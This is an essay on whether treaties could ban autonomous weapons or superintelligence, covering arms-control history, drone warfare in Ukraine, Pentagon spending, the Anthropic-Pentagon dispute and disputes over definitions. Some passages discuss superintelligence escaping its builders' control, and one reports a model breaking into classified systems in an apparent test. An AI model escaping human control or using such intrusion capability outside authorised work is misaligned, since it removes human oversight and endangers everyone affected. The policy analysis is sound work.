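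The feasibility of an agreement depends on four things: how clearly it separates what is allowed from what is not, whether states can comply in a real war, whether they can see if others are complying, and how few states it needs. Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to limit how submarines and bombers could be used rather than ban them, and the limits collapsed in wartime because commanders could not fight effectively within them. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans usually hold better than rules permitting a weapon in some circumstances. For weapons that do not exist yet, they recommend defining the ban by the weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, because nobody can foresee the technical details.

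They also find that an agreement's legal status has made little or no difference to its success. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, and in wartime they hold back mainly because they fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. If this is right, the long dispute over whether rules on autonomous weapons should be legally binding may matter less than both sides assume, although a formal text still helps states agree on what is allowed.

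The evidence behind the model is a table of 44 entries from Scharre's doctoral thesis, running from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. For each entry, the table lists the date, the agreement, its legal status, the type of restriction, the motive and whether it succeeded, which Scharre and Lamberth define as restraint in what states actually do. The table does not score the entries for military value, horribleness or any of the four parts of feasibility. Scharre and Lamberth discuss those factors in their case histories, knowing how each case turned out, so readers cannot use the table to count how often the model is right.

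Nearly all the entries in the table are restrictions that states or rulers adopted, so the table is better evidence of which agreements last than of which proposals become agreements. The campaign against autonomous weapons has not yet produced an agreement. The verdicts are also fairly generous. The ban on land mines counts as generally successful, with some exceptions, although the United States, Russia and China had all stayed outside the treaty. By that standard, a treaty on autonomous weapons could succeed without the three countries that matter most to its critics.

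Some cases fit the model badly, including Japan's restriction of guns. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592, so Japan knew that guns worked. Yet from 1607 the shogun's government gathered the gunsmiths in one city, put them on salaries and ordered very few guns. Japan largely did without firearms until American warships arrived in 1853. Under the model, the military value of guns should have defeated this policy. It probably survived because one government controlled production and had no strong rival at home, which makes it a poor guide to bargaining among many armed states.

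The land mine treaty should encourage campaigners. Mines were useful and widely deployed, and the treaty's simple prohibition depends on a complicated definition that, for example, leaves out mines meant for vehicles. Even so, 164 states had joined by 2022, and governments had removed or destroyed more than 53 million antipersonnel mines.

Perceived horribleness is the hardest part of the model to apply in advance. Police officers may fire expanding bullets at a suspect, but many states forbid their soldiers to fire them at an enemy. Riot-control gas may likewise be used against a crowd but not against an army. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. They explain such cases by path dependence, meaning new prohibitions tend to grow out of old ones. This is plausible, but it makes the model less useful for forecasting, because people may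 learn which weapons seem horrible enough to ban only after states have banned them.

### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons compared

Together, the three accounts suggest eight conditions that favour a ban. The scores are rough, and the ones for autonomous weapons depend on how those weapons are defined.

| Condition | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Met: a rifle could hit the same people | Not met: they can react faster than people and go where people would die |
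| Perceived horribleness | Met: permanent blindness, with no treatment | Disputed: the wounds are ordinary, but a machine selects the victim |
| Not yet in service | Met: armies had test systems but did not rely on them | Partly met: defensive systems are in service, while weapons that hunt people are rarer |
| A clear line | Met: the weapon's purpose is to blind | Not met: states disagree on how much autonomy is too much |
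| Ability to comply | Met: accidental blinding is not a violation | Doubtful: fast combat rewards leaving the decision to the machine |
| Verification | Partly met: doctors would notice the injuries, but the designer's purpose is hard to prove | Not met: the difference may lie in software that outsiders cannot see |
| Few states needed | Not met: the lasers would have cost about as much as a rifle | Not met: the technology is cheap and widely available |
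| Public campaign | Met | Met |

The lasers' good score does not confirm the models, because all these scholars knew about the laser ban when they drew up their conditions. The forecasts of 2015 and 2016 are a better test. Crootof and Watts made them before the expert group first met, and ten years later there is still no treaty. But the forecasts were fairly safe, because most weapons never come under any agreement, and anyone who expected every proposed ban to fail would usually be right.

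The ban on blinding lasers has held for three decades, even though many countries could have built them and the protocol has no inspectors. Verification and the number of states able to build a weapon seem to matter little when armies hardly want it. When armies do want a weapon, each has reason to worry about what the others are building, and a ban without inspections is much harder to trust.

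## How much states want the capability

Blinding lasers did little that a rifle couldn't, but autonomous weapons give armies capabilities that riflemen and remote pilots can't. The war in Ukraine has shown governments roughly how valuable those capabilities are.

### What autonomy adds in combat

Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link that lets a pilot watch video from the drone's camera and steer it into the target. Both sides jam these links by transmitting radio noise. The jamming tends to be worst near the target, so the pilot often loses control in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

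Software can steer a drone on its final approach. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows that image until it hits. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, March 2025), Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that drones needing constant manual control hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation 70 to 80 per cent. A unit that used to need five to ten drones for each hit would now need one or two. Ukraine developed the software by retraining publicly available AI models on data from the front, according to Breaking Defense (2025), so other armies could copy the method fairly easily if they had the data.

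But Bondar's figures don't measure the value of the weapons that campaigners want to ban. A pilot still chose each drone's target, so the drones are not autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. A state could sign a treaty against autonomous weapons and keep nearly all of this gain.

Jamming also gives armies a reason to let drones choose their own targets. Bondar reports that drones in combat can now recognise a target from about a kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres. If the enemy cuts the link five kilometres out, the operator loses contact before the drone is close enough to recognise a target, so the drone must find one itself or be wasted. This takes little extra engineering, because the drone can already recognise a tank, but it turns a guided weapon into an autonomous one. An alternative, which both sides have used since 2024, is to control the drone through a thin optical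 fibre that trails behind it. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

Speed matters most in defence. A missile flying just above the waves may come over the horizon only a minute or two before it hits a ship, so navies let some guns fire automatically. In attack, software mostly speeds up the search for targets. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American forces used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. A chatbot that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon. But at that pace, the person who checks each target becomes the slowest part of the process, and an army that expects its enemy to skip the check has a reason to skip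 it too. The same article says that in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats removed from a draft UN agreement a requirement that humans verify such targets before a strike.

Fast automated weapons can also kill the wrong people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq mistook a British jet and an American jet for incoming missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen.

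Autonomy could also overcome armies' shortage of pilots. A remotely piloted drone needs at least one trained person for the whole flight, and Ukraine, which made around two million drones in 2024, can build them faster than it can train people to fly them. If drones chose their own targets, one soldier could launch dozens. There is little battlefield evidence for this advantage so far. Bondar told Nover in 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported in November that humans still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, though some experts thought weapons that decide to kill were only months away.

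Higher hit rates save money. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and hits 15 per cent of the time, so each hit costs about $6,700. If a $300 guidance module raises the rate to 75 per cent, each hit costs about $1,700. The prices are illustrative, but they show why officers talk about the "cost exchange", what each side spends to destroy what the other has bought. Here too, most of the saving comes from better guidance and little from letting the machine choose its target.

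Remote control can also reduce casualties without autonomy. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry. Driving the robots from a distance protected their operators. Autonomy would add some protection by letting armies keep fewer pilots near the front, where the enemy hunts them.

The war shows clearly that armies value cheap drones and good guidance. It provides less evidence about whether they value machines that choose their own targets, rather than follow a target already chosen for them. The military value of that added ability is still largely a matter of what governments expect.

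### What governments are spending and planning

American expectations for autonomous weapons have risen quickly. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. Congress complained about its slow progress, and in late 2025 the Pentagon moved it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with a budget of $225.9 million, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* notes that this exceeds the $52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps.

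On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would both buy and use drones. He wants it established by 1 October 2027, but it needs legislation (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a memo of 30 November, the preparatory team, Project Agincourt, was to consult Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

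The money is much less certain. More than $53 billion of the group's request depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, June 2026). In April, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) had already described the prospects for such a bill as dim, because the Democrats might win back a chamber of Congress in the midterm elections. In October, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) still described the bill's passage as in doubt. The Democrats then won the midterms. A House spending bill includes $1 billion for the group, MeriTalk reported.

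Even $1 billion would be more than four times the previous year's budget, and the doubts in Congress seem to be more about money and procedure than about autonomous weapons themselves. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed its own robot warfare command. That month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the bill failed, the department would consider giving up some "exquisite" weapons, meaning advanced and expensive ones, to pay for low-cost autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). A willingness to give up other weapons is better evidence of military value than a large budget request. Still, people will fly many of these drones by remote control, so the budget totals overstate the demand for autonomous weapons.

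The Pentagon's own rules may also change. It issued its directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to warn that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on military technology, had said in May that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

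The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version. The revision does not have to remove the safeguards. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from the week of the deadline, notes that the president also told the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command.

Other governments publish much less about their plans. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, found in June that Russia and Ukraine were both adding machine learning to new drones for specific tasks, such as navigating without GPS and homing in on a target. Neither had fully autonomous drones yet. Ukrainian military intelligence said the same month that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. That claim comes from Russia's enemy and does not show how well the drone works.

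Israel has the longest record with such weapons. Its Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1990s, finds enemy radars and dives into them without an operator's approval. Israel sold it to China, among others. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "intelligentised" forms, and its armed forces have since displayed many uncrewed aircraft and vehicles, but Beijing releases no budget figures that can be compared with the American ones. This secrecy probably raises demand elsewhere. The Pentagon justified Replicator by pointing to China, and planners who cannot see a rival's programme have reason to assume it is going well.

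### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon also fought Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over a restriction on such weapons. Anthropic's contracts did not allow the military to use the company's AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February, but he did not call for a ban. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them and that proper oversight does not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

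The following day President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). That label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Amodei wrote that the government had never applied the label to an American company.

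The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under two different laws, according to the company's court brief (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges also noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

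On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

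The Pentagon may have had no plan to put Claude in a weapon and may simply have objected to a company setting limits on military operations. But a treaty would also limit those operations, and for much longer than a contract would. The company's position may discourage campaigners even more, because the supplier that resisted the Pentagon hardest over these weapons thinks the country may eventually need them.

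### The moral case for the weapons

Some supporters of autonomous weapons think a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, or because they see what they expect to see. A robot has no such emotions, and since it does not need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. It can also combine data from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin argued that robots do not have to be perfect, only better than human soldiers, and cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

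In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expect autonomy to arrive in small steps, each making an existing weapon a little faster or more accurate, so there will be no obvious moment to stop. If some of those steps would spare civilians, they argue, a ban is morally questionable as well as impractical. They would rather have governments develop standards gradually, through legal reviews and shared good practice. They also answer the objection that wars without casualties are too easy to start. Any technology that protects soldiers has this effect, they say, and nobody wants to expose soldiers to danger just to discourage politicians from starting wars.

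Arkin accepts that his comparison depends on machines that do not exist yet. In 2013 he opposed a ban but supported a moratorium until the technology could meet the standards of international law. The Red Cross doubts that it meets them today. Its legal adviser Georgia Haines told NPR that autonomous weapons may not be able to tell a soldier who is fighting from one the law protects because they are wounded or trying to surrender.

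Human Rights Watch replied to the point about emotions in 2012, arguing that compassion also stops soldiers from killing and that an army sometimes refuses to fire on its own people. A robot will follow an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one, which would make it useful to a dictator. Russell also doubted that armies would use the weapons only as often as they use current ones. If the harm per strike halves and the number of strikes triples, total harm rises by half.

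Settling whether autonomous weapons are humane requires data on how they perform in combat, and by the time anyone has that data it will be too late for a preemptive ban. The moral case for the weapons also makes a ban harder to win. A government that wants them for military reasons can say, perhaps sincerely, that they are humane, whereas no state said that about blinding people.

### Who would gain from superintelligence

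The claims about military value are far larger for superintelligence than for autonomous weapons, and the evidence is thinner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to states in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligent systems could do decades of military research in a few years, and so give one country a lead over every other as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were a generation or so ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed a large army in a ground campaign of 100 hours.

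This may overstate the advantage. New weapons need factories and testing as well as ideas, and a country with nuclear missiles on submarines could still retaliate unless its attacker used the new technology to find the submarines first. But a government can want a decisive lead, or fear that a rival will get one, without being certain that the technology would provide it.

Governments have already seen a hint of this value in existing AI. Miotti reports that, according to the general who heads the National Security Agency, Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the American government's classified systems within hours, presumably in an authorised test. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version to the public, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Miotti presents this as a warning about where AI is heading, but a defence ministry might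 also see it as a reason to own the next model.

The expected economic gain also makes superintelligence attractive to states, whereas autonomous weapons make hardly anyone rich outside the arms industry. A system that could do nearly any mental work might speed up medicine, engineering and science, and its owners would earn enormous sums. In September President Trump opposed tighter controls on AI and said the world should not "kill the golden goose", according to The New Voice of Ukraine.

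Advocates of a ban reply that nobody can collect these gains, because nobody could control the system. The fullest version of this argument is *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The page argues that the apparent race for dominance is a "race to suicide", and that a leader who understood this would want a treaty and help enforce it. The page concedes that the argument depends on the odds. A government might be reckless enough to try if it thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher, because engineers are nowhere near able to direct a superintelligence.

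Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because even its leaders do not seek their own destruction. That is reasonable evidence that governments avoid acts they know to be suicidal. But North Korea built the weapons despite decades of pressure not to, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence is itself the fatal act. A government that wrongly believed it could build a superintelligence and keep it switched off as a deterrent might well follow North Korea's example.

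### The choice to build as a bet

A simple model shows how much depends on a government's estimate of the danger. Suppose it values winning the race at 10, a catastrophe at minus 100, and a world in which nobody builds at 0. If it alone builds, and it puts the chance of catastrophe at *p*, it expects

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. At the 5 per cent in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the government expects a gain of 4.5 and builds. At 20 per cent, it expects a loss of 12 and prefers that nobody build.

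The numbers are arbitrary, and changing them changes the threshold. A leader who values winning at 50 would build if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 3, while one who rates catastrophe at minus 1,000 would stop at about 1 per cent. The model also sets the value of restraint at 0, although restraint would mean giving up whatever cures and growth a safe superintelligence might bring.

Suppose the government is sure that a rival will build regardless of what the government does. Refraining is no longer worth 0, because the government either suffers a catastrophe caused by the rival or loses the race. Let losing be worth minus 10, and let each side have an even chance of winning if both build. If a second project does not make catastrophe more likely, the results are as follows.

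| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Build while the rival refrains | Refrain while the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −5 |
| 20% | −12 | −28 | −20 |
| 50% | −45 | −55 | −50 |
| 90% | −89 | −91 | −90 |

In every row, a government does better by building than by letting its rival build alone. Even a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent would rather build too, because staying out does not protect it from the catastrophe and gives up any chance of winning. Yet in every row both governments would be better off if neither built, an outcome worth 0 to each.

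A second project probably would add some risk, for instance by making both sides hurry. In the model, a government that expects a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe from the rival's project alone will join the race only if its own project adds less than 5 percentage points to that risk. At 90 per cent, the limit is 1 point. So a leader who believes the danger is extreme, and that racing makes it worse, may stay out even if the rival goes ahead. But leaders may also persuade themselves that their own engineers are more careful than the rival's and that joining makes everyone safer. In the model, a government that believes this will build at any level of risk.

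If the chance of catastrophe is 100 per cent, refraining and building have the same outcome, because the rival's system kills everyone either way, and the only useful action is to stop the rival. This helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares, who think catastrophe is close to certain, accept that countries in a treaty might have to use military force against one that keeps building. They also argue that a strong enough coalition could deter even a leader who does not believe in the danger. This holds in the model, where a government that expects to gain 4.5 by building will stop if it expects to lose more than that from sanctions or an attack. Such threats are much less credible against the United States or China than against a small country.

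The obstacle is greater than for autonomous weapons if leaders believe that their engineers can control a superintelligence, that the first country to build one will stay ahead permanently, and that a rival is going ahead regardless. An army that falls behind in drones can capture one and copy it, as Russia and Ukraine have both done, but a country that falls behind in superintelligence might never catch up. If losing the race is worth minus 50 instead of minus 10, a government that sees a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe will join even if its own project raises that chance by up to about 19 percentage points.

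Leaders who believed that a superintelligence would escape its builders' control would have no reason to want one. That would largely remove this obstacle to a ban, provided they also believed that their rivals thought the same. In the model, a government that puts the risk above 1 in 11 refrains if it trusts the others to refrain, so a treaty mainly has to supply that trust. If it puts the risk lower, it would cheat even on a rival that kept its word, and only punishment would stop it. Most governments are below that threshold for autonomous weapons, because hardly anyone thinks that building a drone endangers the country that builds it. Fear of superintelligence could move governments above it, though Trump's remark about the golden goose suggests that it has not yet moved the United States.

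## Defining what is banned

A government willing to give up autonomous weapons or superintelligence would still have to agree with other governments on how to define them. Scharre and Lamberth argue that simple rules such as "no gas" work best because each side knows what to expect from the other. An ambiguous rule, they argue, can let a weapon gradually come into widespread use. Diplomats in Geneva have been looking for a clear rule on autonomous weapons since 2014.

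### Five definitions of an autonomous weapon

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Red Cross definition is almost the same, covering any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. The two differ mainly in their exceptions. The directive excludes mines, which the Red Cross includes, and puts "semi-autonomous" weapons in a separate class. These weapons, which include most homing missiles, attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

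The 2024 and 2025 versions of the expert group's rolling text cover weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. The "and/or" may widen the definition, since a weapon that identifies and engages a target on its own could qualify even if a person selected the target. The definition also covers an automatic gun that a sailor switches on and watches fire, because the sailor has not helped to identify, select or engage the target.

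China offered the group a much narrower description in April 2018, with five features. The weapon is lethal, no human intervenes or has control during the entire task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It also kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features, any weapon that a person can switch off is exempt.

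Britain's older test, set out in a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine, required an autonomous system to be able to understand "higher-level intent" and choose a course of action to achieve it. The doctrine classed anything less capable as automated. The ministry kept this test in 2017 and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. A House of Lords committee complained in *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* (2018) that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments.

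Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who supports a ban and testified at the 2016 talks, writes in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017) that the argument over autonomy is circular because each side wanted a definition that served its cause. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots favoured defining autonomy as the ability to perform a task without immediate human intervention, which a great many machines can do.

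### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to five systems that armies already use or could easily build.

| System | Pentagon | Red Cross | Rolling text | China, 2018 | Britain, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | No, excluded by name | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loitering munition that seeks radars | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
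| Drone that loses its link and hits the vehicle its pilot marked | No | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Software that proposes targets for a person to approve | No | No | No | No | No |

The Chinese and British definitions cover none of the five. An ordinary land mine meets all of China's criteria except the ability to learn. It is lethal, works unattended, cannot be switched off by the people who laid it, and explodes under a child as readily as a soldier.

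Whether the rolling text covers a mine depends on whether a pressure plate "identifies" or "selects" anything. This question is hard to settle but not very important, because other treaties already deal with mines.

The drone is a harder case. Suppose the marked vehicle drives behind a building after the pilot loses contact, and the drone dives at a similar one nearby. The drone has now selected a target, so it is an autonomous weapon under the first three definitions, although its hardware, its flight and the pilot's intention have not changed. The 2012 version of the American directive addressed this problem by requiring designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that a weapon that lost its link would not attack anything an operator had not already selected. The rule is clear, but whether a weapon complies depends on how well its software can tell similar vehicles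 apart.

None of the definitions covers software that proposes targets. The Future of Life Institute post *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* also excludes target identification, because it assists a human decision. But an officer who approves a target every minute and a half may be deciding very little. A definition based only on whether a human is present doesn't cover such cases, which is one reason diplomats began to discuss the quality of human control.

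### Meaningful human control

The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. According to Wallach, nearly every state in the talks had adopted it by 2016, but they disagreed about what it meant. Under the loosest reading, an officer exercises control by ordering an attack in advance and then releasing the weapon. The strictest reading requires a person to take part in selecting and killing each target in real time. Most versions in between depend on how well the person understands what the weapon will do, how closely they can direct it, and whether they can stop it.

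Wallach prefers the strict reading and illustrates its consequences with a four-legged robot that carries explosives to a military outpost by satellite navigation. While the robot is walking, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. Under the strict reading, someone would have to inspect the site before the explosives could detonate. But the same reading might also ban many cruise missiles, because commanders can do little or nothing to change where they land after launch. Wallach expects states to insist on a definition that separates autonomous weapons from the weapons they already own.

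The American directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", avoids this difficulty. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by choosing a well-tested weapon and a suitable place to use it, without being able to intervene afterwards. "Control" suggests that someone could still intervene, so the choice of word determines whether an army may use a weapon that is out of radio contact, where autonomy is most useful.

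A third possibility is to control the circumstances of an attack. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of an attack, and on using the weapons where civilians are present. A commander who sends a munition to look for warships over a stretch of open sea for ten minutes has a good idea of what it will hit, even without a communication link to it, but would have very little idea if it spent six hours over a city. This approach seems the most workable because officers can measure time and area, although it doesn't determine what the limits should be.

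### Why states moved to two tiers

A comprehensive ban makes every weapon that fits its definition illegal. States that own automatic ship guns therefore push for a narrow definition, while campaigners who worry about loopholes push for a broad one. The two-tier approach eases this conflict, because states can accept a broad definition if they may still use many of the weapons it covers, under conditions such as the Red Cross limits.

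The Red Cross's own proposal would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and weapons that target people. Much of the rest, including missile defences, would remain lawful with restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's post also sorts weapons by what they attack. It describes weapons aimed at crewed vehicles and installations as less worrying than those aimed at people, since the targets are more likely to be military, and says there are no known calls to prohibit automated defences on ships. Sorting by target avoids most of the argument about how much autonomy is too much, but leaves some difficult cases, such as a weapon that recognises cars and kills whoever is inside.

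Other governments would put far fewer weapons in the prohibited tier. In 2023 the United States, Britain and several allies proposed draft articles prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed to attack civilians or whose effects armies cannot limit as the law requires. Existing law already forbids such attacks. China adapted its list to the same structure in 2022, calling weapons with its five features "unacceptable" and others acceptable if armies follow the law.

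Two tiers appeal to governments partly because those with opposite aims can both support them. Agreeing on this structure is useful progress, because the group can move from arguing about whether a ship gun is autonomous to arguing about which weapons to prohibit. But the campaign began with the dispute over what to prohibit, and agreement on the structure is weak evidence that states are close to settling it.

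### Honest difficulty and convenient definitions

Some of the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons would remain even if every government were sincere. Wallach points out that autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Earlier arms control agreements often limited quantities, such as the number of warheads or the range of missiles, but autonomy has no obvious unit. Even the word "select" is unclear. If an officer tells a weapon to destroy any tank in a valley within the next hour, the officer selects the class of target and the weapon selects the particular tank. Some missiles home in on a radar, and some munitions circle for hours until a radar switches on. Both search with a sensor, and they differ mostly in how long and how widely they search.

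China's description is hard to explain this way. An army has little reason to want a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills regardless of the target, so China would lose nothing by banning such weapons. The description could reflect a sincere fear of runaway machines, but a treaty based on it would exempt every autonomous weapon China is known to have, including its radar-seeking Harpys.

The British case is less clear. The definition came from a doctrine on uncrewed aircraft, and its drafters may have wanted to reserve "autonomous" for machines that think. But it also let ministers renounce fully autonomous weapons without giving up anything the armed forces might soon buy. Britain kept the definition for years after critics pointed this out, which suggests that convenience had more to do with keeping it than with writing it.

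The United States has opposed a treaty for most of the campaign, even though its definition of autonomous weapons is broad and closely resembles the Red Cross's. This is the strongest sign that disagreement over definitions was a secondary obstacle, because it shows that a state can accept a fair definition and still object to the ban itself. The disagreement slowed the talks and gave reluctant governments something respectable to argue about, but resolving it would probably not have produced a treaty.

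### Leaving the definition until last

When governments demand a definition before they will negotiate, campaigners can fairly reply that negotiators often settle a treaty's definitions at the end. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed themselves to a ban on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", without agreeing which ones do. The final definition, settled in Dublin in May 2008, leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks a single target and has electronics to destroy or disable itself. Germany and France owned artillery shells of this type.

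Self-interest therefore shaped the definition in a successful treaty too. Governments with interests to protect could sign because of the exemption, which was narrow enough that the ban still covered most of the weapons that had been killing civilians.

Wallach recommends the same order for autonomous weapons. States would first endorse the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about humans, then work out the marginal cases. They would accept exceptions from the start for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, and anyone who wanted a further exception would have to show that people could control the weapon. States could also begin with cases nearly everyone agrees on, such as autonomous weapons that can launch nuclear warheads.

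The cluster munitions precedent only partly supports leaving the definition until last. The governments that joined the Oslo talks wanted a ban, and opponents stayed away. Opponents do take part in the Geneva talks, and a state that fears the final definition has a strong reason to prevent negotiations from starting. Postponing the definition helps states that are genuinely unsure where the line should go, but it does little to overcome resistance from states that oppose drawing one at all.

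### Superintelligence as an outcome

Most campaigners define superintelligence by what it could do. The 2025 statement does so, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Such definitions explain well what people fear, but they have a serious defect as law, because an inspector can find out whether a system outperforms everyone only after someone has built it. That is too late if the fear of losing control is justified.

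*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes this objection to an even looser definition, which covers anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans in all areas.) A rule defined only by the final harm cannot take effect until the harm has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. The essay recommends banning specific precursors with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties do, and holding developers liable for reaching those thresholds, regardless of intent.

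The outcome definition would also be easy to evade. Today's best models surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming but remain unreliable at other work. A company could keep citing such weaknesses to argue that its system did not meet the definition, much as Britain could always say that its weapons did not understand higher-level intent. The definition does have the advantage that it would never cover a system that does only one thing, such as designing proteins.

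Politicians also use the word "superintelligence" loosely. In September President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### The traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

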